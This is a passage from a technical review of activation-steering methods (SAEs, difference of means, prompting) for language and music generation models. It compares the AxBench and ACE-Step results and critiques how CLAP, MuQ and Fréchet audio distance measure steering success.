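In language models, SAEs have a poor record as steering tools. Wu and colleagues tested steering on 500 concepts per layer in their AxBench benchmark. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, fine-tuning with low-rank weights (the kind Concept Sliders train) 0.615, difference of means 0.239 and SAEs 0.165.

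On ACE-Step, by contrast, the SAE beat both difference of means and prompting. Differences in scoring may explain much of the reversal for prompting. AxBench doesn't compare the steered response with the one the model would otherwise have given, so a prompt can change the answer completely without lowering the score. In the music benchmark, every departure from the original track lowers the method's score. The language models in AxBench had also been trained specifically to follow instructions.

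The reversal between SAEs and difference of means needs another explanation. AxBench steers with one SAE feature per concept and takes the concept from an automatic label for that feature. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the SAEs' poor results to these labels. But when they used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while the steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

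Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as low-rank fine-tuning but worse than prompting. Keeping only the best matches makes this an easier test than AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature and report that AxBench did not, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from the features and their labels than from the tuning.

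The ACE-Step method departs further from AxBench by summing many features, up to 510 for mood, and choosing them with contrasting prompts. Staniszewski and colleagues tried 36 combinations of feature counts for each attribute on a separate set of prompts and kept the best. Difference of means has no equivalent setting, so some of the SAE's lead may come from the extra tuning. The lead is also inconsistent. With both methods applied in the functional layers, the SAE does better on seven of nine attributes under MuQ but only five under CLAP, and listeners slightly preferred difference of means.

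The two benchmarks therefore don't contradict each other. On ACE-Step, SAE features worked well as components of a steering vector when they were chosen using labelled prompts. AxBench tests whether a single automatically labelled feature is a good control. The closest musical equivalent is the MusicGen experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which only a quarter of the features moved the music toward their own examples.

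### How well CLAP and MuQ follow the sound

The benchmark depends on MuQ and CLAP scores being accurate measures of the music. Staniszewski and colleagues checked this by analysing the SAE-steered clips with other tools and correlating the results.

| Attribute | Other measure | Correlation with MuQ | Correlation with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Spectral centroid | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Tempo | Note onsets per second | 0.982 | 0.986 |
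| Vocal gender | Voice classifier, applied to the isolated vocals | 0.830 | 0.965 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look because each point is an average over all the clips at one steering strength. Suppose the true tempo rises with strength, and CLAP scores follow it with a standard deviation of 0.05 across strengths. Suppose also that each clip's score contains a random error of 0.10. For single clips, the correlation between score and tempo would be

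$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.10^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

Averaging over 100 clips cuts the error to 0.01 and raises the correlation to 0.98. Scores can therefore often be wrong about individual clips even when the correlation between averages is 0.98. Averages also hide cases where steering works very well on half the clips and not at all on the rest.

Any two quantities that rise steadily with steering strength will correlate strongly, even if they measure different things. If steering toward "happy" also made the music louder, loudness would correlate with the mood score. The spectral centroid is a weak check on mood for the same reason, since it measures brightness. A correlation of 0.998 means that clips with happier scores were brighter on average, but it does not show that they sounded happier.

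Onset rate is a similarly unreliable measure of tempo. A song at 90 beats per minute with four hi-hat strokes per beat has six onsets a second, while one at 150 with one stroke per beat has 2.5, so an onset counter would rank the slower song as faster. Zhao and colleagues used onsets too, whereas Facchiano and colleagues used a beat tracker, so the "tempo" results from these studies don't all describe the same change. Running several beat trackers and an onset counter on the same steered clips would show how often they disagree.

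Evidence from listeners partly supports CLAP. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) reports that, of the measures it tested in a large survey, versions of CLAP trained on music came closest to human judgements of how well clips matched their descriptions. But *YuE* (2025), which introduces a lyrics-to-song model, reports a clear failure of CLAP. The model's CLAP score was notably low, even though listeners rated it highly for following instructions and it also scored well on CLaMP 3, another audio-text model.

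Zhao and colleagues used a version of CLAP trained on general audio, so the survey's result for music-trained versions doesn't directly support their figures. Even if CLAP's scores closely matched listeners' judgments of whole clips, that would not show that CLAP can detect a small change in one attribute.

*Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that would suit steering better. It breaks a prompt into separate questions about musical attributes and gives each to a suitable detector or audio-language model, instead of computing one overall similarity score. A steering study could ask whether a clip contains a piano, whether it has a singer and whether the singer is female, which would catch clips counted as "male" because nobody sings.

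### What Fréchet distance misses

Fréchet audio distance is a poor judge of steering for a different reason: it compares whole collections, not each clip with its own original. With only one number per clip, the formula is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a collection's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose the number represents tempo and steering raises it by 2 in every clip. The distance is then 4, even if every clip sounds perfect. Now suppose that steering replaces each song with a different one from the same collection. The distance is 0, although nothing of any original song remains in its steered version. Fréchet distance can therefore penalise a successful edit and overlook a complete failure of preservation.

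Different measures of distance between collections can also rank the same controls differently. Zhao and colleagues report both the Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy. Adding a note name to the prompt changed the music slightly less than the weakest steering did by Fréchet distance (0.107 against 0.113), but about eight times as much by maximum mean discrepancy (0.414 against 0.052).

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) proposes another distance, MAD, which ranked music models more in line with listeners' preferences than existing measures did. The rank correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.07), so the evidence is still weak.

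Small differences in Fréchet distance are also hard to assess, because the metric gives one value for a whole set of clips. CLAP gives a score for every prompt, so researchers can compare two methods prompt by prompt and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), two versions of the same system that differed only in their random seed had Fréchet distances of 0.424 and 0.437 on 100 prompts. Without repeated runs, researchers cannot tell whether a gap of that size in a steering study comes from the method or the seed.
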